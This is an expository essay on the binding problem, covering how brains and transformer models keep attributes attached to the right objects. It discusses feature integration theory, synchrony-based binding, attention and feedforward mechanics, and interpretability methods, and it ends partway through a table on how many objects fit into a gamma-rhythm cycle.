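# The binding problem in brains and in transformers: how attributes stay attached to objects

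## The binding problem, and what a transformer has to solve it with

The binding problem is the question of how a system that registers several features of several objects records which features belong together. Neuroscientists and psychologists have argued over it since about 1980, and neural network researchers have since taken it up. The standard case is vision. Roelfsema (2023) explains in *Solving the binding problem* that the visual brain spreads its description of an object over many regions. Neurons in area MT respond to the direction of motion, neurons in area V4 to colour and fragments of shape, and neurons in higher areas to whole categories of object. This causes no difficulty when only one object is in view, but when there are two, each activates its own set of neurons across the same regions, and the activity alone may not show which colour goes with which shape.

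A system that loses track of which features belong to which object makes a binding error. It reports features that were present but combines them incorrectly. Psychologists also call this an illusory conjunction.

### Two scenes with the same sum

Take two scenes. The first contains a red square and a blue circle, the second a red circle and a blue square. Suppose that a system has one vector (a list of numbers) for each of the four features, that it represents an object by adding the vectors of its features, and that it represents a scene by adding its objects. Then:

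First scene: (red + square) + (blue + circle) = red + blue + square + circle

Second scene: (red + circle) + (blue + square) = red + blue + square + circle

The simplest choice of vectors gives each feature its own place in a list of four.

| | red | blue | square | circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Sum, first scene** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
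| Red circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Sum, second scene** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Longer or more elaborate vectors wouldn't help, since the order of addition never affects a sum. No later stage of processing can distinguish the two scenes either, because it receives the same input for both. Other ways of combining vectors, such as multiplication, do produce different results for the scenes.

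*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the distinction using two codes. The feature code of a scene lists which features are present, and the object code lists which objects are present, where an object is a particular set of features. The object code determines the feature code, but not the reverse. A viewer who knows that a scene contains two objects, two colours and two shapes still needs one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, to know which colour goes with which shape. The gap widens quickly. In one of the paper's synthetic datasets, a viewer who knows that all seven colours and all seven shapes are present still needs about 47.7 bits to know which objects are there.

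The square and the circle are in different places, but this resolves the ambiguity only if the system links each location to the shape there. Von der Malsburg, in *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, retells an example from Frank Rosenblatt's 1961 work in which four neurons detect features. One responds to a triangle anywhere in view, one to a square anywhere, one to any object in the upper half of the visual field and one to any object in the lower half. An output neuron has to detect a square in the upper half, so it fires when the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active. When a triangle appears above a square, all four neurons respond, and the output neuron fires even though the square is in the lower half.

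Von der Malsburg called this fusing of several objects into one indistinct whole the "superposition catastrophe". Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a red apple and a green pear, which a code that represents colours and shapes separately cannot distinguish from a green apple and a red pear. They argue that this weakness accounts for much of neural networks' failure to generalise as people do.

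### One unit for every combination

An obvious remedy is to give each combination of attributes its own neuron or unit, called a conjunction cell. A "red square" unit and a "blue circle" unit would respond to the first scene, and two other units to the second. Brains have some conjunction cells. Roelfsema gives the example of a neuron that responds only to red vertical lines, so its activity indicates that the colour and the orientation go together.

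Giving every combination of features its own unit requires too many units. With 10 colours, 10 shapes, 10 textures and 10 directions of motion, 40 units are enough to register each feature separately, but a unit for every combination requires 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000. That is not many for a brain or a modern neural network, and the scheme might work if objects had only four attributes. But each further attribute with ten values adds ten to the number of units for separate features and multiplies the number for combinations by ten. At ten attributes the counts are 100 and 10 billion, without allowing for the same object appearing in different places. Roelfsema notes that there are more possible conjunctions than neurons in the visual brain.

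Using a separate unit for each combination also makes learning less efficient. A unit for red squares has no built-in connection to a unit for red circles, so what the system learns about the first does not carry over to the second, and a new combination has no unit at all. Von der Malsburg made a related criticism of the layered networks of the time: training could produce the conjunction cells needed for a given task, but it took a great many examples, and the resulting cells were useful only for that task. Conjunction cells are therefore a plausible answer for combinations that are common or important. For the rest, a system must be able to join features as needed.

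### A different question with the same name

"Binding" also refers to the unity of consciousness, in which sights, sounds and thoughts come together in one experience. Revonsuo (1999), in *Binding and the Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness*, separates two kinds of binding. Stimulus-related binding is any neural processing that represents the unity of an object in the world, conscious or not. Consciousness-related binding is whatever produces a unified experience. Each can occur without the other. In anaesthetised animals, neurons still synchronise in response to a visible object, though in Revonsuo's view the animals have no experience to unify. In dreams, people experience coherent objects without any outside stimulus.

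Philosophers draw a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) describes a driver at a red light who sees the shape, colour and motion of the car in front as belonging to one thing, which is objectual unity. There is also something it is like for the driver to watch people cross the road while a song plays on the radio, which is phenomenal unity. The two-scene problem resembles objectual unity, but solving it does not require consciousness, since any system that can reliably give the square's colour has solved it.

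Even the narrower question has more than one form. *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding* (van der Velde and de Kamps, 2015) cites a review by Jerome Feldman that distinguishes visual feature binding from variable binding, the assignment of words to their roles in a sentence. Most of the brain research concerns visual feature binding, but a language model that reads "a red square and a blue circle" faces a problem closer to variable binding.

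### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the network design behind current language models and many image models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for translation. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, which has 512 numbers in the paper's base model. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward step, which works on each token separately. Both steps add their output to the token's existing vector, so the vector accumulates information from layer to layer.

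For the attention step, the model multiplies every token vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for each token. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the step is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of a key. The model takes the dot product of each token's query with every token's key and divides the resulting scores by √d to keep them from growing too large. For each query, the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. The base model does this eight times in parallel in every layer, using eight sets of matrices called heads, so that different heads can pick out different relations between tokens.

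In "a red square and a blue circle", if the query for "square" scores 4 against the key for "red" and 0 against the key for "blue", the attention weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, ignoring all other words. The vector for "square" then receives colour information almost entirely from "red". If the scores are equal, it receives half from each colour. If the same happens at "circle", both shapes receive the same mixture, which doesn't indicate which colour belongs to which shape, the same problem as with the plain sum. Attention can therefore bind colours to shapes only if training has produced queries and keys that match the right pairs.

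Attention does not depend on word order, so the model also adds a position encoding to each token's starting vector, a pattern of numbers determined by the token's position. Without it, if every token could draw on every other, our two scenes would again be indistinguishable, because "red square, blue circle" and "red circle, blue square" contain the same words and "square" would end up with the same vector in both. Models that generate text also have a mask, which prevents a token from drawing on later ones. In "a red square", information can pass from "red" to "square" but not back, while in "the square is red" it can pass only from "square" to "red".

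The feedforward step applies the same small network to every token vector separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets. This step can build conjunction cells. With the four-place vectors from the table, a hidden unit that computes max(0, red + square − 1) gives 1 for a red square and 0 for a red circle or a blue square. But for the summed scene (1, 1, 1, 1), it gives 1 whichever scene produced the sum, and so do the matching units for the other three combinations. The feedforward step can use a binding when the right features, and only those, are already in the same vector, but it cannot bring them together from different vectors.

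### When two objects share a vector

A transformer starts with one advantage over the summing system. "Red", "square", "blue" and "circle" each have their own vector from the first layer, so they have not yet merged. But attention still has to connect each colour to its shape.

For images, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied a transformer directly to a sequence of image patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image, split into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, gives 14 × 14 = 196 vectors. A patch on the edge of the red square contains both redness and part of the straight outline, so their shared location already does part of the binding. But the whole square spans many patches, and the model still has to work out which of them belong to the same object.

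Two objects can still end up in one vector. An image patch may straddle the border between them. In text, a word such as "both" or "they" may refer to the two together, and the vector from which a language model predicts the next word may draw on everything before it. The clearest case is a pooled vector, which has to summarise a whole scene or sentence. Many image models use one to classify the image. The survey *Vision Transformers* (2022) describes how they add this vector, called a class token, to the patches, although it corresponds to no part of the image.

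Huang and colleagues measured how much information such pooling loses. They made images of 18 coloured shapes, ran them through the image model DINOv2-Large, and trained classifiers to recover which of 64 possible objects each image contained. The classifiers recovered 92.2% of the information about which objects were present from the patch vectors together, and 48.5% from the class token. Classifiers for the colours and shapes removed about 91% of the errors that a trivial guess would make, from either source, so most of what the class token had lost was information about which colour went with which shape.

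A class token may well do better with two objects than with eighteen, which make a crowded picture. Even with eighteen, the token was far from a plain sum of features. It held 42.4% of the information about objects that the features alone don't determine, while a record of which features were present would hold nothing about how they were paired.

### Terms from interpretability research

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal vectors represent. Much of their work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the view that a vector is a weighted sum of directions, each standing for one feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write it as:

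f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here f is the model's vector, each a is the fixed direction for one feature, and each z is the strength of that feature in the current input. They distinguish this claim from a second one often made alongside it, that a weighted sum of the vector's entries is enough to recover each feature. If red, blue, square and circle were the only features, the formula would give the same vector for both of our scenes.

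In this field, superposition means storing more features than the vector has dimensions. It works because few features are active at once, so their directions can overlap slightly without much interference. Garg and colleagues proved that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The superposition catastrophe is a different problem that can occur even when features don't overlap. The vectors in the table have four features in four dimensions with no overlap, so every feature can be read perfectly from the sum, but the information about which features were paired is lost.

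A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a dictionary, which usually has far more entries than the vectors have dimensions. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and discourages using many entries at once. Researchers then inspect the inputs that activate an entry and label it as a feature, such as "red".

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's vectors, such as whether an image contains a red square. The classifiers that Huang and colleagues used were probes. A probe's success shows that the vectors contain the information, but, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, the model may not use it.

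Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its internal state. Researchers run the model on one input, save part of its internal state, and substitute it for the corresponding part during a run on another input. Suppose a language model reads a description of the second scene, in which the square is blue, and is then asked the square's colour. At a middle layer, the researchers replace its vector for "square" with the one from the first scene. If the answer changes from "blue" to "red", that vector carried the colour. If the answer stays "blue", the model must be finding the colour some other way, perhaps through a tag that "blue" and "square" share.

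## From 1980: feature integration theory and attention to locations

Rosenblatt's four neurons failed because nothing connected the square to its place in the visual field. The psychologists Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* that attention makes this connection in human vision. Attention here has its everyday sense of concentrating on one part of a scene, and is different from the query-and-key step called attention in transformers.

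### One location at a time

Treisman and Gelade distinguish dimensions, such as colour and orientation, from features, which are values on those dimensions, such as red and vertical. In their theory, the visual system registers features automatically and across the whole field of view at once, but it analyses each dimension separately and so does not yet register which features belong together. The viewer then attends to one location after another, which combines the features at each location into a single object.

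In *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*, Treisman later added a master map of locations. Each feature has its own map, which connects to the master map. Activity in the map for red shows that something red is in view, but not where. When attention selects a place on the master map, it retrieves the features that the feature maps hold for that place. The viewer can then compare the resulting object with remembered ones and recognise it.

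The two scenes from the earlier table activate the same four feature maps. Attention removes the ambiguity by selecting one object at a time. In the first scene, attending to the square's location selects only "red" and "square".

People do not see colourless shapes wherever they aren't attending, which seems to conflict with the theory. Treisman and Gelade answered that the visual system also joins unattended features, but relies on expectation to do so. For example, even without attention, people are unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky. When expectation doesn't help, features may be paired at random.

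### Searching for a green T

Treisman and Gelade measured the time it takes to inspect locations one by one. In their first experiment, six people looked at cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters and pressed one key if a target was present and another if it was not. The other letters were green Xs and brown Ts. In the conjunction condition, the target was a green T, which people could not identify by colour or shape alone. In the feature condition, the target was either a blue letter or an S, so one feature was enough.

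Suppose that people check letters one at a time, spend t milliseconds on each, and stop when they find the target. With n letters on the card, the average times are:

Target absent: a + t × n

Target present: a + t × (n + 1) / 2

Here a is the time taken by everything else, such as pressing the key. Each extra letter adds t milliseconds when there is no target and half as much when there is one. If people instead take in all the letters at once, extra letters should barely change the response time. The table gives the measured slopes for this experiment and two later ones in the same paper.

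| Target | Background | Target present (ms per item) | Target absent (ms per item) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue letter or S | green X, brown T | 3.1 | 25.1 |
| Green T | green X, brown T | 28.7 | 67.1 |
| Red O (easy colours and shapes) | green O, red N | 20.5 | 39.5 |
| Green T (similar colours) | green X, blue T | 55.1 | 92.4 |
| R | P and Q | 27.2 | 52.1 |
| R | P and B | 9.7 | 40.5 |

The search for a green T among green Xs and brown Ts fits one-by-one checking well. Search times rose in an almost perfectly straight line as letters were added, and the slope with a target present was 0.43 of the slope without one. With 30 letters, the fitted lines give about 1.3 seconds to find the green T and 0.5 seconds to find a single-feature target. When the card held only one letter, finding the green T took 422 milliseconds, no longer than finding a single-feature target. The green T was therefore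 harder to find only when there were other objects whose features could get mixed up with its own.

Several of the other experiments count against the explanation that the conjunction search was simply harder. Making the colours and shapes harder to tell apart nearly tripled the slope, but search times still rose in a straight line with display size. Searching for a medium-sized ellipse among smaller and larger ones took longer on average than searching for the green T, yet the times levelled off as the display grew. In the letter searches, when the background had only one kind of letter, people were slower if that letter looked more like the target, as a B looks more like an R than a Q does. Adding Ps made the search for an R slower among Qs than among Bs, because a P and the tail of a Q make an R, while Ps and Bs contain no such pair of parts.

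Treisman and Gelade also tested whether practice could create a detector for green Ts, in effect a conjunction cell. Two people completed 1,664 trials each, and their search times still rose linearly with the number of items displayed. This is a very small sample, and the paper leaves open the possibility that longer or different training might work.

Two more experiments tested whether people can know what is present without knowing where it is. People saw brief displays and reported both the target and its position. When they misplaced a conjunction target by more than one position, they identified it at chance, with 50% correct in one experiment and 45% in the other. When they misplaced a single-feature target that far, they were correct 68% and 75% of the time. They could detect an orange letter with little idea where it was, but they could not tell a pink X from a blue O without locating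 it at least roughly.

### Errors when attention is busy

If people can't attend to each object, they should make binding errors. Treisman and Schmidt tested this in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (1982) by giving people a competing task. Prinzmetal describes one of their experiments in detail in *Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (1981). People briefly saw three coloured letters in a row, with black digits on either side. They reported the digits first and then whether a particular target, such as a red N, had been present.

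People may wrongly answer "yes" because they misperceived a colour or guessed, as well as because of a binding error. Treisman and Schmidt therefore compared two kinds of display without the target. If the target was a red N, the first kind might contain a green N, a red X and a blue S, so that wrongly pairing the red with the N would produce the target. In the second kind, the X might be brown, leaving no red to mispair. People wrongly reported the target on 35% of the first kind and 22% of the second, and this difference of 13 percentage points is the evidence for binding errors. In another of their experiments, people saw a display for about 200 milliseconds, then reported the digits followed by any coloured letters. Treisman reports binding errors on about a third of trials, nearly as many as correct pairings.

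The errors disappeared when Treisman and Schmidt removed the digit task, but Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, pointed out that the conditions also differed in exposure time, uncertainty about location and how soon people could report the letters. People might have seen the correct pairings and then forgotten them while reporting the digits. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, tested the effect of this delay by telling people only after the display whether to report the letter or the digits first. Binding errors were less frequent when people reported the letter first, but they did not disappear, so the delay cannot explain all of them.

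Other results from the same work fit the theory less well. Binding errors were most common when the target letter was just to the side of a digit nearer the centre of gaze. It made no difference whether the letter that supplied the wrong colour was inside or outside the digits. If the errors arose because attention covered both letters at once, both positions should have mattered. Henderson and McClelland also attribute many binding errors between close neighbours to crowding, the visual interference between nearby objects. They conclude that people can bind a few well-spaced objects at once, but that this ability breaks down under heavy load. This weaker version of the theory fits the evidence better than a strict rule of one object at a time.

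Prinzmetal's own experiments showed that distance alone does not determine which features combine. People looked for a plus sign in rows of circles, some of which contained a single vertical or horizontal line. They reported a nonexistent plus on 22% of trials when the two lines were in the same row and on 15% when they were in different rows, although the distance between the lines was the same. Features are therefore more likely to combine within a perceptual group, and some grouping must take place before binding is complete.

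### Patients with parietal damage

Stronger evidence that binding depends on location comes from RM, a stroke patient with damage to both parietal lobes. Friedman-Hill, Robertson and Treisman reported the case in 1995. UC Davis' announcement, *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together*, describes a person who could see a letter's shape in one place and its colour in another. RM made binding errors even without a brief display or a competing task. In one test, RM could look at two coloured letters for up to ten seconds and still combined the shape of one with the colour of the other on 23% of trials.

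The review *A world unglued* reports that RM was also very poor at saying where objects were, either on the screen or relative to each other. Treisman's account attributes both problems to an inability to use the master map, without which a person cannot retrieve features by location. A single patient with extensive damage can't establish that. Henderson and McClelland also cite their own computer model, which can reproduce the effects of this kind of damage even though it processes a few objects in parallel.

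Cohen and Rafal (1991), in *Attention and Feature Integration*, reported a more controlled comparison in a patient with a parietal lesion on one side. The patient made many more binding errors on the opposite side of the visual field while a digit task held attention at the centre. Those errors fell sharply without the digit task. The lesion was the same in both conditions, which suggests that the drop was due to attention.

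### Objects that move

A location stops identifying an object once the object moves. Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs (1992) proposed that the visual system opens an object file, a temporary record that holds an object's features together and follows the object as it moves. In the experiment behind the idea, as Treisman describes it, two squares appear with a letter briefly visible in each, and then the empty squares move to new positions. A single letter appears in one of them, and the viewer names it as quickly as possible.

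People responded about 30 milliseconds faster when the letter had previously appeared in the same square than when it had appeared in the other. Both letters had been on the screen equally recently and equally far away, so the advantage must have moved with the square. The file can persist even when the object's features change. In Treisman's example, a viewer who saw a frog turn into a prince would perceive one character that had changed. In this theory, attention to a location creates the binding, and the object's continuous path through space and time preserves it.

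### Conjunction searches that are too fast

By the late 1980s, Ken Nakayama had found conjunction searches that took much less than 60 milliseconds per item. Treisman confirmed this with highly distinct colours, sizes, orientations and directions of motion. People found combinations of colour and size very quickly but combinations of motion and orientation slowly.

Treisman replied that people can dismiss a whole set of items by a single feature. Someone looking for a green bar that moves up and down can ignore everything that moves sideways, and any green bar that remains must be the target. The viewer then finds a conjunction without binding each item's features. The 1980 paper had already allowed for something similar when items are in separate groups and a viewer can attend to each group as a whole.

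Jeremy Wolfe's guided search model uses this shortcut in every search. Each feature map raises the priority of locations that contain one of the target's features. In the search for a green T, the green Xs gain priority from their colour and the brown Ts from their shape, while the green T gains from both. Attention visits locations in order of priority, so it tends to reach the target early. Noise in the signals sends it to some wrong letters first, so less distinct features produce steeper slopes. The review *Attention and binding in visual working memory* notes that Wolfe and Todd Horowitz went on to identify features by their ability to guide attention in this way.

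Guided search still leaves the final binding to attention. But its feature signals must include locations before attention arrives, or they can't add up at the right place. Treisman and Gelade, by contrast, had suggested that precise locations might not be available at that stage.

### Does attention create bindings or preserve them?

Gayet and Aydemir (2025) challenge the theory more directly in *Feature Integration Theory revisited*. They ran eight experiments with 34 people each. Participants memorised four briefly shown objects. A cue, given either before the objects appeared or after they had gone, marked two of them as likely to be tested. Participants then had to recall the features of one object, and the researchers measured binding by how well success on one feature predicted success on another.

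Gayet and Aydemir found that attention strengthened the binding between features such as colour and orientation equally whether the cue came before or after the display. Because a cue after the display cannot affect initial perception of the objects, they conclude that attention keeps features bound in memory but is not needed to bind them in the first place. They found no effect of attention on the binding between a feature and its location, which suggests that this binding forms without attention, as guided search requires.

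Gayet and Aydemir presented these results as a conference poster, and they do not entirely rule out the older view. The cue made two objects more important, but people may still have attended to all four while they were visible. Treisman and Gelade had also allowed that features may separate again as memory fades. But the experiments do undermine the assumption that viewers who fail to report a pairing never formed it.

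Rangelov and Zeki (2014) raise a different challenge in *Non-binding relationship between visual features*. They showed people single bars and asked for each bar's colour or orientation. Accuracy on the two was independent even though people were attending to the bar, so attention may not always be enough for binding. But a single bar has no other object to exchange features with, and people could answer correctly without binding anything.

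### What to expect from other systems

Feature integration theory predicts that a system that registers features separately and must inspect objects one at a time to join them will detect a single feature easily, however many objects are present. It should make more binding errors when objects share features, as when a red square appears among red circles and blue squares, and still more when something prevents it from inspecting the objects one at a time. Treisman and Schmidt's two kinds of display can test whether these are binding errors. If they are, the system should falsely report a red square more often when red and a square are both present in different objects than when one of them is missing. Researchers have since used similar displays to find binding errors in image models.

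## From 1981: the hypothesis that synchronised firing binds features

In feature integration theory, attention keeps objects apart by selecting them one at a time. The hypothesis of binding by synchrony also separates objects in time, but by only a few milliseconds. Neurons that code the features of one object fire together, at a slightly different moment from those that code the features of another. Several objects can then share the same neurons without a shift of attention.

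### A second signal in the same neuron

According to *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* (Velik, 2012), Charles Legéndy, Peter Milner and Christoph von der Malsburg independently arrived at the idea that synchronised firing binds features. Milner's 1974 model of shape recognition had to separate a figure from its neighbours before identifying it. He suggested that the cells responding to one figure fire in step with each other and out of step with the cells responding to other figures.

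Von der Malsburg (1981), in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, traced the binding problem to a gap in the standard theory of the brain. That theory describes the brain's state by which cells are active, so it cannot express relations between them, such as that two cells represent parts of the same object. He proposed that the fine timing of the cells' activity expresses these relations. Correlations in timing also rapidly switch synapses (the connections between neurons) between a conducting and a non-conducting state, so the grouping determines which cells can influence each other.

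Later work concentrated on timing. *Synchrony Unbound* (Shadlen and Movshon, 1999) rejects the hypothesis but explains it clearly. In this account, each neuron has to carry two signals. Its firing rate indicates how well the stimulus matches the feature that the neuron codes, and the synchrony of its spikes (brief electrical pulses) with those of other neurons indicates which group it belongs to. Membership can change from moment to moment, so the "red" neuron can join the "square" neuron in one scene and the "circle" neuron in the next, without a new cell for either combination.

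### Two objects in one cycle

Suppose that the four neurons from the earlier table fire rhythmically at 40 hertz, or 40 cycles per second, so that each cycle lasts 25 milliseconds. The neurons for one object fire at the start of each cycle and those for the other fire halfway through it. Over 100 milliseconds, the spikes occur at these times:

| Neuron | Red square, blue circle (ms) | Red circle, blue square (ms) |
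|---|---|---|
| red | 0, 25, 50, 75 | 0, 25, 50, 75 |
| blue | 12.5, 37.5, 62.5, 87.5 | 12.5, 37.5, 62.5, 87.5 |
| square | 0, 25, 50, 75 | 12.5, 37.5, 62.5, 87.5 |
| circle | 12.5, 37.5, 62.5, 87.5 | 0, 25, 50, 75 |

Every neuron fires four spikes in both scenes, so the spike counts are the same, just as the summed feature vectors were. The scenes differ in when the neurons fire. If both objects are red, the red neuron can fire twice per cycle, once with each shape.

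Another neuron can read the pairing if it acts as a coincidence detector, which fires only when its inputs arrive almost together. For example, a detector connected to the red and square neurons might fire when their spikes arrive within 5 milliseconds of each other. It would fire 40 times a second in the first scene but never in the second, where the spikes always arrive 12.5 milliseconds apart.

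This detector is itself a conjunction cell, as Shadlen and Movshon object, and having one for every pairing would again require too many neurons. A circuit could instead have one reader neuron for each colour. Each reader receives spikes from its colour neuron and from a line that all the readers share, and it fires when the two coincide. To find the square's colour, the circuit lets only the square neuron's spikes onto the shared line. The red reader then fires in the first scene and the blue reader in the second. With ten colours and ten shapes, this requires ten readers and a way to switch each shape neuron onto the line, rather than 100 conjunction cells.

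Real spikes vary in their timing. If the timing of each spike in the example is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds, spikes from the correct pair fall within the 5-millisecond window about 92% of the time, and spikes from a wrong pair less than 1% of the time. With a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds, the figures are about 52% and 27%. The detector could still distinguish the pairs by accumulating evidence over several cycles, but that would take longer.

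### Whether neurons can detect coincidences

*Neural synchrony in cortical networks* (Gansel, 2022) reviews evidence that several properties of neurons favour inputs that arrive together. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold, and that threshold is lower when the voltage rises quickly, as it does when many inputs arrive at once. Excitation can also trigger inhibition shortly afterwards, which may leave only a few milliseconds for inputs to add up. Gansel also argues that neurons fire too seldom, and the visual system works too fast, for downstream cells to rely on counting spikes. The human cortex has only enough energy for an average of less than one spike per neuron per second, and visual information takes only 10 to 15 milliseconds to pass through each processing stage.

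Shadlen and Movshon calculate how often input spikes would coincide by chance. In their example, a neuron has ten inputs, each of which fires independently at 10 spikes per second. Together they deliver 100 spikes per second, or an average of half a spike in any 5 milliseconds. The probability that at least three more spikes arrive within 5 milliseconds of a given spike is 0.014. A neuron that needs four spikes in such a window would therefore fire only about once a second by chance, so its firing would be a useful sign of synchrony. If it needed only three, it would fire about ten times a second by chance. The scheme works in this sparse network, but Shadlen and Movshon argue that real cortical neurons receive far too many inputs for it.

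The low firing rates that Gansel describes are also a problem for the hypothesis, because a neuron that fires ten times a second can take part in only one of every four cycles of a 40-hertz rhythm. To bind features reliably within one cycle, the brain would need many neurons for each feature, so that some of them fire in every cycle.

### One bar or two

Researchers usually look for synchrony with a cross-correlogram. They take every spike at one recording site, measure how long before or after it the other site fired, and plot how often each delay occurred. A peak at zero means the two sites tend to fire together, and further peaks at regular intervals mean they also share a rhythm. But a stimulus can make two sites fire together just by activating both at the same moment. To correct for this, researchers can compare spikes at one site with spikes at the other from a different presentation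 of the same stimulus, and subtract the coincidences they still find from the original count.

In the best-known experiment, from 1989, Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and colleagues recorded from the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised cats, where neurons respond to short edges in small parts of the visual field. They chose sites up to 7 millimetres apart whose neurons preferred the same orientation but responded to different places. They moved either one long bar across both places or a separate short bar across each. The sites synchronised strongly for the long bar, weakly for two short bars moving in the same direction, and not measurably for short bars moving in opposite directions. The neurons' firing oscillated at 40 to 60 hertz, so each cycle lasted 17 to 25 milliseconds, and on average neither site lagged behind the other.

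Each site received a similar local edge in all three conditions, so the synchrony depended on the stimulus as a whole. The hypothesis predicts this if the visual system treats the long bar as one object. But the long bar also activated the neurons between the two sites, which could have helped to synchronise them. The short bars are the better comparison because they left the gap between the sites empty whichever way they moved, and the effect was weaker with them.

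Andreas Kreiter and Singer (1996) dealt with both the gap and the anaesthesia. They recorded from the motion area MT in awake macaque monkeys, using pairs of sites that responded to the same part of the visual field but responded most strongly to different directions of motion. A single bar moving in a direction between the two activated both sites, and their firing synchronised. Two bars, each moving in one site's preferred direction, also activated both sites, but with little or no synchrony. Since the sites responded to the same region, a gap between them can't explain the difference. The stimuli still differed physically, and the monkeys did not have to report how many objects they saw.

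Miguel Castelo-Branco and colleagues (2000) changed the apparent number of objects while keeping the stimulus almost the same. They used two overlapping striped patterns that drifted in different directions. People see either two surfaces sliding over each other or one surface moving in an intermediate direction, depending on the brightness where the stripes cross. In anaesthetised cats, neurons that responded to different patterns synchronised when the brightness favoured one surface but not when it favoured two. The cats were unconscious, so the perceptual judgements came from people. Similar experiments in awake monkeys later failed to find the effect.

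Synchrony also occurs without anaesthesia. *Dynamics of striate cortical activity in the alert macaque* (2000) found that synchrony with millisecond precision was common in the primary visual cortex of two alert macaques during visual stimulation. It weakened as the distance between neurons increased, and nearly 90% of the pairs that fired together also oscillated. These results show that the brain has the kind of signal the hypothesis requires, but not that it uses the signal to bind features.

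These experiments tested the grouping of edges across space or of different directions of motion. None tested whether neurons for a colour synchronise with neurons for a shape. Shadlen and Movshon treat these as different problems. A colour and an orientation at the same place may be bound by their shared location, but the parts of a large object are in different places. The recordings are therefore more direct evidence about which edges form an object than about which colour goes with the square.

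### Synchrony and what an animal perceives

Fries, Roelfsema and colleagues (1997), in *Synchronization of oscillatory responses in visual cortex correlates with perception in interocular rivalry*, linked synchrony to perception in awake cats. The cats had had a squint from an early age, so they perceived the signals from their two eyes in alternation rather than together. When the researchers showed a pattern to one eye alone, the neurons responding to it fired in synchrony, with a rhythm in the gamma range (30 to 90 hertz, according to Velik). The researchers then showed a conflicting pattern to the other eye. They could tell which pattern the cats perceived because the cats' eye movements followed it.

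Neurons responding to the perceived pattern became more synchronised and oscillated more regularly, while those responding to the suppressed pattern became less synchronised. Neither group changed its firing rate. These results strongly support the idea that synchrony can carry information separately from rate, and that this information matters for perception.

This finding is weaker support for binding. The animals perceived one pattern and lost the other, so synchrony could have selected a pattern rather than recorded which features belonged together. A test of binding would need an animal to perceive two objects at once, with the neurons responding to each object firing in step with one another and out of step with those responding to the other object. Synchrony that only strengthened one set of signals would not produce this result.

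### Phase as a tag in models

Computer models show what a system could do if it bound features by timing. In these models, a unit's phase is the moment in each cycle when it fires. Units with the same phase are bound together, whatever they represent.

John Hummel and Irving Biederman (1992) built a neural network that uses synchronised firing to recognise objects from line drawings. It describes an object as a set of simple solid shapes, such as bricks and cones, and the relations between them. Its units represent properties such as "curved", "above" and "larger than", so without binding the network could not distinguish a cone on top of a brick from a brick on top of a cone. Connections separate from those that excite or inhibit units synchronise the units for edges that probably belong to the same solid, for example because they line up or meet at a corner. When a cone is on top of a brick,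 the units for "cone" and "above" therefore fire together, and those for "brick" and "below" fire together at a different time. Later layers learn to recognise objects from these groups.

Hummel and Biederman built the grouping rules into the network's special connections, and synchrony only passes the resulting groups to later layers. The brain would likewise need some process to determine which neurons should fire together. When the units representing two solids happen to fire in phase, the network can attach the properties of one solid to the other, which is the model's equivalent of an illusory conjunction.

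Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde (1993) used phase to bind things to roles. Their network can infer from "John gave Mary a book" that Mary owns the book. It has units for John, Mary and the book, and further units for the roles in giving and owning. The units fire in three phases:

| Phase | Thing | Role in giving | Role in owning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | John | giver | |
| 2 | Mary | recipient | owner |
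| 3 | book | gift | possession |

At first, only the units for things and for roles in giving are active. The rule that a recipient comes to own a gift consists of fixed connections from "recipient" to "owner" and from "gift" to "possession". Activity passes along these connections and keeps its phase, so "owner" starts to fire in step with "Mary". This requires no connection between those two units, and the rule works equally well if the recipient is John.

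Phase 2 indicates only that Mary, the recipient and the owner are the same individual. It has no meaning of its own, so the network can use it as a variable tag, attaching it to any person or object it is currently representing and reusing it for another later.

### How many objects fit into a cycle

Each object needs its own part of the cycle, long enough for all its neurons to fire without overlapping with those of the next object. If a cycle lasts T milliseconds and each object needs a slot of p milliseconds, the number of objects N can be no greater than:

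N = T / p

A rhythm of f hertz has a cycle of T = 1,000 / f milliseconds, so N = 1,000 / (f × p), rounded down. Velik reports proposals that neurons in a synchronised group fire within 1 to 10 milliseconds of each other. Taking that as the range for p gives these limits across the gamma range:

| Rhythm | Cycle | 10 ms slots | 5 ms slots | 1 ms slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Hz | 33.3 ms | 3 objects | 6 objects | 33 objects |
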